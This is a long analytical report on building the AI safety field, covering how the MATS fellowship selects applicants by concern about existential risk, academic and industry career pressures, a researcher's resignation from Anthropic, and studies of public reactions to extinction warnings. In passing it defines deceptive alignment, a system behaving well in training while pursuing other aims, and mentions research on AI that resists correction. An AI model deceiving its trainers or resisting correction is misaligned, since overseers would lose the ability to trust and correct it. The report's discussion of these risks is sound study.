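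One reader thought these barriers were pointless because anyone who wanted money or status already knew to go into AI. MATS largely agreed that it was unlikely to add to the excitement about AI, and it had begun to advertise on Twitter and on a popular YouTube channel. But it kept selecting for concern about existential risk. The programme offered fairly easy access to scientists at the leading AI companies, which would appeal to people who just wanted to work in AI. MATS feared that these people would take places from others who were motivated by existential risk, then use their new skills in capabilities work. It also feared helping to launch "safety" projects that made AI easier to sell but no less dangerous, at a time when new funders might not see the difference. It hoped to be less selective once the field had grown.

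MATS roughly estimated that the benefit of one more typical safety-focused fellow equals the harm of five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers do work with little bearing on the risk. Suppose a fellowship accepts someone who later joins a capabilities team and turns away someone who would have done safety work only with the fellowship. If losing the safety researcher counts as a harm of 1, adding the capabilities researcher counts as 0.1 to 0.2. On MATS's estimate, then, losing the safety researcher accounts for at least five-sixths of the total harm.

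The argument for selecting on motive therefore depends mainly on places being scarce. It is weaker if the rejected applicant finds another way into the field, and it doesn't apply to a fellow who does good safety research for the sake of a career. But places are scarce, and Kidd has written that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better, including some who have already worked on AI safety.

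MATS still has this policy, in milder language. It now tells applicants that it looks for people "genuinely committed" to alignment, security and responsible governance, and that they should already know the main accounts of how AI could cause catastrophe. It is less clear how much motive counts in practice. When the interviewer for The Cognitive Revolution asked in January 2026 how MATS assessed people, Kidd mentioned CVs, coding tests, research tasks set by mentors, independent projects and a grasp of the basics, but not motive. He added that an applicant who had never heard of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, would do badly with some mentors, but that this probably wouldn't matter to mentors who study how models work internally.

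### Did agreement about risks predict who got in?

MATS's summer 2026 application asked applicants to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests whether this score predicted which applicants would appeal to the programme's "streams", the mentors or groups of mentors who choose fellows. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and 189 people were on at least one list.

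MATS almost certainly produced the 31 analyses on the website, although the site names no author or publisher. The analyses use application records and mentors' evaluations from five rounds, which outsiders would not have, and they recommend changes to the next round. Their introduction, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May. An AI tool may have done part of the work, since a note beside one data problem reads "Saved to project memory".

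Of the 2,203 applicants, 2,199 had a score. Divided into fifths by score, they fared as follows.

| Fifth of applicants | Number | Average score | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants with scores in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be ranked by a stream as those in the lowest fifth. The score is still a poor guide to individuals, because about 85% of the highest fifth were not ranked by any stream. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a better score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time (95% interval 61% to 69%), compared with 50% if the score were unrelated to ranking.

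Part of the relationship may be circular. The analysis doesn't establish whether the streams could see the score. If they could, reviewers may have favoured applicants who agreed with MATS. The score may also reflect preparation, since people who have read widely about AI safety are likely to have both better research to show and a more orthodox ranking. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* examines whether the score adds to the programme's combined rating of skills. Among 791 applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage, the skills rating alone identified the ranked applicant 68% of the time. Adding the score on risks raised this to about 71%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

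It is also unclear what the score measures. The published analysis doesn't include the reference ranking, so outsiders can't tell whether extinction ranked first or was listed at all. Even a perfect match shows only that an applicant agrees with MATS about which risks are worst. An applicant could sincerely rank loss of control first but apply because she wants a job at an AI company. Someone who ranks it third, behind pandemics and dictatorship, could be prepared to spend their life working on any of the three.

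Most importantly, applicants who get onto a stream's list may not go on to do good research. MATS's coding test predicted admission fairly well in three successive rounds, but its scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. The same could be true of the score on risks, but mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when the analysis appeared.

Earlier rounds offer a little evidence about how well motivation predicts mentors' ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared what MATS knew about successful applicants with their mentors' later ratings, in three rounds of 55 to 67 fellows each. In the two more recent rounds, this information included a reviewer's score for motivation to work on AI safety. All the information combined accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, and no single item was a strong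 predictor in all three rounds. The analysis summarizes these figures as less than 25%, but two of the three are higher. Samples this small tend to make such a model look more predictive than it is. One of the four parts of the mentors' rating is "mission alignment", which should have made motivation look more useful than it is for research alone.

These ratings cover only people who got in, so they can't show how badly an unmotivated applicant would have done. MATS can still check its new score against fellows' ratings without running an experiment, because the summer fellows were due to finish the main programme in August 2026. With ratings for all 126 people who received offers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25 or more between the score and the ratings.

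### Should a fellowship select on motive?

MATS has more reason to care about its recruits' motives than Vanessa, the alignment researcher who chooses her recruits' problems for them. Most MATS fellows work on an independent project planned with their mentor, and about three-quarters stay on for another six to 12 months with much more freedom. A fellow who cares only about publishing can then drift towards whatever publishes well. Similarly, Kidd thinks many roles in finance, human resources or marketing don't require deep commitment to the mission, while people who lead organisations or work independently benefit greatly from it.

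LASR Labs has less need to check applicants' motives because it controls the projects. Participants choose among proposals that all aim to reduce existential risk, then work in a team with a supervisor. In its latest advert, LASR asks for technical ability, clear communication and the ability to explain how a project would do some good, but it doesn't ask applicants to be worried about extinction. Someone with ordinary ambitions can do useful work during the 13 weeks, though LASR doesn't control what they do afterwards.

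Selecting on motive gets harder once applicants know which answers the programme favours. MATS publishes advice on getting in, and Kidd recommends taking a BlueDot course first. An applicant could learn the expected ranking of risks in an evening, or ask a chatbot for it. People with friends in the field will already know it, so the question may favour applicants with connections as much as those with conviction. A list of past courses and programmes is no better a sign of commitment. How many types of AI safety activity applicants reported had almost no relation to whether a stream ranked them, and MATS suggests asking instead what people have built, published or contributed.

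Low pay used to be a more convincing test of applicants' concern about existential risk than asking them to rank risks, because accepting it meant giving up money. But the test works only if the fellowship doesn't lead to high pay later. Kidd now estimates that even junior engineers at the leading AI companies earn around $350,000, and that those who work on safety earn no less. Someone who only wants such a job might happily live on a fellow's stipend for three months.

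Selecting people who agree can also deprive the field of critics. In its 2023 post, MATS worried that fellows would defer to their mentors and fail to examine important assumptions. It told them to "download but don't defer", let them change mentors, and housed people from different streams together so that they would argue. It also made each fellow write down which danger their research addressed and how it would help. Kidd compares MATS to an index fund that backs many theories about how to make AI safe. Scoring applicants against a single ranking of risks is in tension with this approach, because it favours people who already agree.

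But people need some shared knowledge to disagree usefully. One reply to the 2023 post argued that newcomers learn most by deferring to experienced researchers at first, and that the field should worry more about those who learn only from other beginners. People can also agree about which risks are worst and still disagree about what to do. For example, two people who both fear extinction may disagree completely about whether studying a model's internal workings will prevent it.

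Selecting for concern about existential risk can also turn away able people, and the MATS figures give a rough idea of how many. If MATS had automatically rejected everyone with a score in the lowest fifth, reviewers would have had 449 fewer applications to read, but the program would have lost about 17 of the 189 people whom streams wanted. Rejecting the lowest two-fifths would have removed 887 applications and about 40 of those 189 people, or roughly one in five. Nobody knows whether those 40 would have gone on to do safety work. The analysis cites an internal memo in which Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to AI safety, but the analysis itself recommends keeping the score without trusting it blindly. It seems better to ask applicants with low scores to explain their rankings than to reject them, especially if they have done good research.

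### Adverts and rejection letters that discourage people

A demanding advert can also put off people whom the programme would have accepted. LASR Labs warns that people from under-represented groups are more likely to doubt their applications, and urges them not to rule themselves out. Nawab encouraged people who "might otherwise count themselves out too early". SPAR requires no research experience and points out that many past participants lacked some of what their project asked for. MATS mentions fellows who applied without much hope and got in, but it also advises people who mainly want coursework or a credential to reconsider, and calls it "a feature and not a bug" that some very capable people decide not to apply.

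None of these programmes tells applicants that they don't need a particular belief about extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but wants to work on alignment may reasonably wonder whether LASR would accept her. LASR could say that it welcomes sceptics who take the problem seriously, without hiding its own reasons.

Adverts that stress urgency also make rejection harder to take. In summer 2026, MATS made no offer to 2,077 applicants, 63 of whom it put on a waiting list. Many of the 2,077 had presumably accepted the argument that the problem was urgent and short of talent, then learned that there was no room for them. Kidd says applications grow by 40% to 70% a year while the field grows by about 25%, so the odds of receiving an offer are falling.

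Kidd calls it "deeply unfortunate" if many people turn away from AI safety because they can't break into it, though he thinks the calls for urgency are justified. He points out that people rejected by Harvard or Google can usually go to another good university or company, but AI safety employs only a few thousand people. Often the best remaining choice is a doctorate or an ordinary technology job, which is frustrating for anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years. In his first month in the field, somebody told Kidd that he would have to work out "what tier of god-tier you are". He hopes the field can become broader than that remark implies. He has suggested publishing application statistics or giving rejected applicants individual advice, though such advice is expensive.

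SPAR offers unsuccessful applicants general reassurance that "rejection isn't a judgment on your potential to contribute to AI safety", and explains that each mentor chooses separately, often for a very specific skill. Staff at Kairos have also tried to word their decision emails to encourage people whose talents lie elsewhere to consider other work, without leading strong candidates to give up after one refusal. A standard email can't easily do both, because the strong candidates most inclined to doubt themselves may think the suggestion of other work is meant for them.

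## Effects on careers in universities and AI companies

People who finish a fellowship still need a job. A university researcher who says she fears extinction depends on colleagues who may find the idea absurd. At an AI company, her managers may share the fear, but what she wants to say about it could hurt the business.

### How universities penalise the subject

Talking about extinction can harm an academic career even if no one at the university forbids it. Professors choose new colleagues largely by their papers and grants, and professors were among the most dismissive people Hobbhahn spoke to. A reviewer who thinks existential risk is unscientific may mark down a paper that gives it as a motive, even though they would have accepted the same experiments with a different introduction.

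David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers were correspondingly reticent about existential risk in their formal writing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by remarking that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They chose to discuss the risk openly, but wrote for researchers who were already interested and did not try to persuade anyone that it was likely.

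Researchers who work on AI's present harms complain of penalties too. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how they and alignment researchers see each other. Alignment researchers believe that others punish them socially and professionally for raising their concerns in good faith. Some researchers who warned about biased algorithms also suffered professionally, often at companies that now spend heavily on alignment. These grievances don't show how common such penalties are, but they suggest that subjects other than extinction are unwelcome too.

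A researcher who is open about existential risk may lose one source of funding and gain another. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so much of the field relies on donors connected to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, including universities. It is also Transformer's main funder. Colleagues who distrust effective altruism may think less of a researcher who takes its money.

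Part of the penalty comes from worried researchers publishing fewer academic papers, whether or not they explain why. If you expect human-level AI within two years, spending months on a conference paper looks like a waste. Hobbhahn, who now runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Many safety researchers post their results on LessWrong instead. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. A hiring committee may then reject an applicant for a thin publication record without considering their views on extinction.

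The career penalty for talking about existential risk has probably shrunk. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and student demand has pushed some language researchers to start studying models' inner workings. Academics who raise the risk are also joined by respected researchers such as Hinton and Bengio, who co-wrote the scenario paper. But in autumn 2025, the PhD student whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed still expected derision for bringing up an intelligence explosion. Academics may now find it easy to study alignment but still awkward to say they do it to prevent extinction. Krueger has been outspoken for years and has a professorship, but that may not be typical, because people whose careers ended over it are harder to find and quote.

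### Does the focus on existential risk exclude researchers?

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the close association between AI safety and existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. The paper adds that this association could lead the public to think the field is only about existential risk, and could turn people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe against safety measures in general.

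Their evidence is a review of published research. On 1 November 2023 they searched two indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage of a system's life cycle. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, about one in seven.

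Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included theoretical work on systems that modify themselves or resist correction, along with the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering long practised in fields such as aviation, and also stress that existential risk remains an important subject.

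The review shows that a great deal of safety research never mentions extinction. This is unsurprising, because a search for "robust" brings in a large statistical literature, and the review left out internet forums and most preprints, where the most worried researchers tend to publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. A count of papers also can't show that anyone avoided the field because of how others described it. That would require asking researchers who considered AI safety and chose something else.

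The 383 papers in the review include work on learning from human feedback, interpreting models and whether a system will accept correction, all of which matter to alignment. A young academic who fears extinction from AI can build an ordinary publication record on these problems and decide separately how much to say about her motives.

### Can the definition be too broad?

If AI safety covers everything that makes AI less harmful, work with no bearing on existential risk can count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this definition appealing, but in tension with the stated goal of many safety researchers and organisations, which is to prevent catastrophes from future systems.

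How broadly "AI safety" is defined can affect who gets hired. Suppose a donor who fears extinction pays for a professorship in "AI safety". The department could, in good faith, appoint someone who helps image classifiers cope with mislabelled photographs. The broad definition would then have helped a researcher who might otherwise have felt excluded, but the alignment researcher whom the donor had in mind would not get the job. Appointing people because they fear extinction would be no better, since they could still do irrelevant work. The donor could avoid both mistakes by naming the problem that the new professor should work on.

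### What people inside the field thought had gone wrong

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the people most concerned about existential risk as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that the community merges its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge.

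Such a community offers a newcomer a career path that doesn't depend on sceptical professors, because its members can advise her, fund her and read her work. But their approval may count for little elsewhere, so she may find it hard to leave for an ordinary academic job. A study of this kind can describe a culture, but it can't measure how many scientists the culture has put off or show whether its beliefs about AI are wrong.

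Insiders have made similar criticisms. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research nonprofit FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them what mistakes the field had made.

| Complaint | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract argument | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Some voices push views that are too extreme or weird | 4 |

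Two of the eight who called the field insular said it needed more contact with universities. They said that much of its research appears only on forums, where it usually gets less peer review, and that the field misses talent elsewhere in machine learning. Two others disliked jargon such as "p(doom)" (someone's probability of disaster from AI) and "x-risk", which can make the field seem like a cult. Another two thought colleagues who saw extinction as infinitely more important had been too quick to dismiss researchers who work on discrimination and concentrated power.

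Krueger disagreed with those who wanted milder language. He thought people in the field were too scared to use sensational phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and state the concern clearly.

The numbers are minimums, since McLean didn't ask everyone about each complaint. All 17 people already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several of them criticised, was available. McLean also didn't ask academics outside the field what had alienated them. Still, the most common complaint was about long, untested arguments, which the researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot also disliked. An academic who wants to be open about extinction could start by running experiments, publishing them where her colleagues will read them and dropping the jargon, while still saying why she does the work.

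### Did warnings help to create the AI companies?

Some critics say that warnings about powerful AI have mostly encouraged people to build it. Bristow and colleagues summarise the criticism as a claim that the alignment narrative helps recruit staff for companies whose products already do harm. Some people in the field have a similar worry. Five of the 17 experts McLean interviewed thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong.

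The founders' concern about AI safety is fairly well documented. According to McLean, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is on record as largely motivated by AI safety, and OpenAI's founders gave safety as a primary concern. Anthropic's founders were researchers who left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. Transformer also traces OpenAI's founding to earlier warnings about AI. But founders have an interest in giving a noble motive, and outsiders can't easily tell a sincere wish to keep AI safe from an ordinary wish to control it.

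It is harder to say whether the warnings made powerful AI arrive sooner. OpenAI made the breakthrough that led to GPT in 2018, a year after Google introduced the transformer, the design GPT depends on. But as Transformer notes, training a language model then took only a handful of specialised chips, so a university laboratory could in principle have done it. Somebody else would probably have made the same breakthrough, perhaps later, and a delay of even a year or two would matter to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time. Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI, so their fears didn't bring them into AI, but did lead them to start a serious competitor to OpenAI.

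Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's interviewees, accepted this history but thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because the release of ChatGPT drew the attention of the public and policymakers.

A founder who treats a warning about AI as a reason to build it must also believe that somebody will build it anyway and that he would be more careful than they would. In resignation posts quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Jacob Coxon described this reasoning at Anthropic, writing that its staff expect nobody else to behave responsibly and so feel that they have to build it themselves, whatever the danger. People can accept everything an organiser says about extinction and still disagree about whether this reasoning is right. An organiser who thinks it is a mistake to join an AI company should therefore say so and explain why, because the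 warning alone could lead a listener to the opposite conclusion.

It is less clear what draws ordinary staff. Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to devote her career to the risks of AI and ends up building large language models at a technology company, reading about safety in her spare time. They say this approximates a real career path but do not estimate how many people follow it.

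Coxon's career only partly fits the theory. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he studied mathematics at Cambridge and then worked in commodities, and GPT-3 was his "wow moment". He joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It seems that AI's capabilities attracted him and he grew worried later. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, reportedly because he thought it more transparent about safety, and continued to work on pre-training. Anthropic's reputation for taking the danger seriously had attracted someone who was already a capabilities researcher.

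### What employees risk by speaking openly

Extinction seems to be an ordinary topic of conversation inside Anthropic. Coxon told Wired that colleagues spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time" for humanity, which is consistent with what company researchers told Field, Douglas and Krueger about internal discussions. Employees take a greater risk when they discuss the subject with outsiders.

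A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a result would look, and hardly any were about whether it was right. A former researcher there also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. The employee said that this affected which projects people took on, since few want to spend months on work they may not be able to publish. He asked Transformer not to name him because he feared professional retaliation. McLean reported in 2024 that some people at the leading companies had also signed contracts that limit what they can say about their employer, in some cases for life.

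Yet two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger and that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads work on how people can supervise very capable systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He said he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

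Both men lead safety research, so saying that AI is dangerous comes close to describing their jobs. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon called the company irresponsible, and it is much harder to stay at a company after saying that. The difference suggests that Anthropic employees can be fairly open about extinction risk as long as they don't accuse the company of making it worse. The cases of two people who felt free to speak can't show how Anthropic treats less senior employees, and OpenAI may well be stricter.

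Employees can also speak together. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" launched in July 2026 with more than 1,100 staff signatures. A company can sideline one critic far more easily than a thousand, so signing probably poses little risk to each person's career. A signature also reveals less about what each person believes than speaking alone would, as with the one-sentence statement of 2023.

### What Coxon gave up and gained

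Coxon first took his concerns to his managers. He also considered moving to a safety role, but told the Wall Street Journal that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race", as Mint reports. Before leaving, he consulted Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now works on AI safety. Kokotajlo told him that quitting was right.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months. Staff there have to stay for six months to keep any of their shares, so he left with none, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, particularly from Google, but after years of work and presumably with their shares. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. He also said that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but that he worried about pressure to cut corners later.

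His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. The Speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify as the council considered new AI safety laws. Few researchers get this much attention at 27, and he almost certainly would not have got it by staying in his job and writing careful papers.

Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, which could be worth a lot of money if the company goes public in 2027. *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard, describes how he called them "blood money" at Stanford University in November and admitted that he had them anyway because he liked money. People ridiculed him online, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. Anthropic went public the same month and ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, so the Anthropic shares he gave up may have been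 valuable too.

Coxon now plans to work for a nonprofit. He would prefer to do safety research, but thinks there isn't enough time for it and that only political action will slow the companies down. His case shows that a capabilities researcher can leave, speak freely and still have choices, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior employee who had no shares in another company and whose resignation post nobody read.

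### Students who change their plans

Far more people will hear a warning about extinction as students than as employees of an AI company, and some students change their plans because of it. It is hard to tell how many. The Chicago organiser knew of three students who had left university, while Josh in Vancouver was surprised by how few people changed their plans. Each report covers a single group, and organisers are more likely to remember the student who left than the many who finished their degrees.

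*How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, argues that most newcomers should not immediately drop the careers they had in mind, even if they feel that AI safety or another favoured cause is important. Its author worries about how quickly career advisers steer newcomers towards whichever causes currently rank highest. The advice seems sensible for people who have only just heard the argument for AI safety, since a student can keep examining it while studying. But someone convinced that AI will transform the world within a few years may reply that waiting has serious drawbacks too.

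A rough calculation shows what that reply depends on. Suppose a student who wants to work on AI safety has two years of her degree left, and would get 20% less done each year without the degree. In the short case, AI makes further work pointless after four years, while in the long case she has 30 years. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier recruitment example.

| | Short case | Long case |
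|---|---|---|
| Leaves now | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 30 × 0.8 = 24 |
| Finishes first | 2 | 28 |
| Effect of leaving | +1.2 | −4 |

She should leave only if she thinks the short case at least 77% likely, because 1.2 × 0.77 roughly equals 4 × 0.23. The threshold falls to 38% if the degree adds only 10% to her work, or from 77% to 53% if each year of work counts three times as much in the short case because so much depends on it.

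The result changes most if her university will let her come back. Suppose she takes two years off, can tell by then which case she is in, and returns to finish her degree if it is the long one. She loses only 0.4 in the long case (2 × 0.8 + 26 = 27.6, compared with 28) and still gains 1.2 in the short one, so leaving is the better choice if she thinks the short case is more than 25% likely. A student who is tempted to leave should therefore ask about a leave of absence first.

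All of this assumes she finds useful work straight away. If that takes her two years, she gains nothing by leaving in either case. MATS turned down about 94% of its applicants in summer 2026, and many of them already had good degrees.

### Distress

The evidence on distress consists mostly of anecdotes, such as Nanda's remark that the subject can be depressing. Coxon told AFP that he felt "fine" and was more scared about the state of the world than about his own life, though the reporter noticed him sometimes staring into space. He had just spent two months under intense media attention, so nobody can say how much of the strain came from his beliefs about AI.

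None of this evidence shows how common such distress is, or that people who hear about extinction in a course become more anxious than those who read about it in the news. By late 2026 most students had probably come across the idea. An organiser who avoids the subject may therefore spare them little distress, and also denies them the chance to discuss it with somebody who knows the field.

### What to tell someone before a costly change

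Anyone who urges a student to change careers because of existential risk should tell her how widely experts disagree about the size and timing of the risk. Her decision may depend more on whether the danger is five or 20 years away than on how large it is. She also needs an honest account of her chances of finding a job. Fellowships' success rates don't provide this because they leave out rejected applicants.

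A future academic should ask which publications her department will count and who will pay for her research after the first grant ends. Someone with an offer from an AI company should ask whether her team will make models safer or just more capable, who has to approve what she publishes, and what her contract will stop her from saying after she leaves. She should also ask when her shares vest and decide well before then what would make her resign, because thinking clearly will be harder when a large sum is a few weeks away.

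## How the public and politicians respond to warnings of extinction

People who will never work on AI safety still influence it through their votes and what they ask of politicians. A campaigner who warns them about extinction may want them to believe the warning, worry about it, support a policy or take action. A message can achieve one of these without the others. One listener may come to believe that AI could kill everyone but feel no fear, while another may worry but doubt that any law would help. Many people back strict rules in a poll and never write to a politician about them. Most studies measure belief or worry, because a survey can do that in minutes, but campaigners mostly need action.

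### The case that extinction messages fail

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction will not build a mass movement. Two of the four co-authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now campaign on AI safety, so they share the fear behind these warnings but criticise them as a tactic.

Some writers give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction from AI may fail to persuade people. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes stories about AI systems rapidly improving themselves feel unreal. Finally, people engage more readily with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

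Most of the evidence for these barriers comes from research on other subjects, such as cancer care, advertising and memory, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the same barriers apply to AI. Their claim that people avoid the subject of death also fits badly with their favourite example, which is itself about a death. In August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, Google searches for "AI suicide" rose far above searches for "AI extinction". The paper suggests that parents responded because they could imagine losing their own child, which supports the point about personal relevance much better than the point about avoiding death.

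The paper acknowledges one earlier success, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved the public. Its explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. By the same reasoning, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, eight months after the paper came out, may have given people something to picture when they hear about losing control of AI.

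The search data are weak evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but a worried person might have searched for "superintelligence" or the title of a book instead. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative but limited.

### Eighteen messages in competition

The same paper reports a more useful test, a survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. The aim was to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative.

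Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The sample was large enough for this purpose, since each person saw each message about three times. But each theme was tested with only three wordings, and one odd line about an AI therapist was enough to lower the average for mental health.

The method also forces people to rank the messages, so one theme would have finished last even if all 18 messages had made people keener to act. There was no comparison group that saw no message, and participants didn't have to sign anything. The focus groups also complicate the finding that the jobs theme did best. Participants cared deeply about losing work but rarely thought of it as a political problem, because they felt it was up to them to retrain.

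The paper's abstract overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It was worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, the age at which student groups do much of their recruiting. The test is decent evidence that a campaigner with one sentence to persuade an ordinary American to sign a petition in late 2025 should have written about jobs or children, but it doesn't show that a warning about extinction puts people off.

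### What people think after hearing the warning

Measuring the effect of a warning requires asking people the same questions before and after they hear it, and preferably also asking a similar group who never heard it. Kestin and Soares made the before-and-after comparison at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

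About 180 people came, and 89 completed anonymous surveys before and after. Their mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most people didn't change their answer, and newcomers' answers changed most.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
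|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the argument before.)

The people surveyed had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they already put the risk far higher than most AI researchers do. The study had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the argument from the effect of being asked twice, or from the wish to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the reported average rise is too large.

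The sample of experts is too small to support much of a conclusion. Two of the ten lowered their estimates, and Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments. Participants were also asked about their earlier familiarity only after the event, when a good talk might have made some of them feel they had known less than they thought.

The event affected support less than belief, because support was already high. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no question about whether people planned to act on the risk.

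In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. To check that a single reading could change opinions at all, they also gave one group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Among the 97 people whose answers they kept, the packet made views of AI's effect on society more negative and reduced confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the data on safety testing were about 37 times more likely.

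The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk. The packet seems to have worsened people's impression of AI in general without clearly persuading them of this danger, which worries the field most. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers. They also asked different questions before and after the reading about both loss of control and safety testing, so some of the apparent change on safety testing could come from the questions. The result about society is the most trustworthy because that question was the same both times.

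A smaller pilot supports the same conclusion. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control scored highest on average and an explanation of why AI systems might seek power scored lowest, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The pilot had no comparison group, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson also asked people how much the text had changed their minds, which encourages them to overstate the change.

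None of these studies is strong, but they all cast doubt on the claim that people cannot engage with the subject. Many people become more worried after spending an hour, or even a few minutes, on it. No study followed participants beyond a single session, so the worry may have faded by the following week.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

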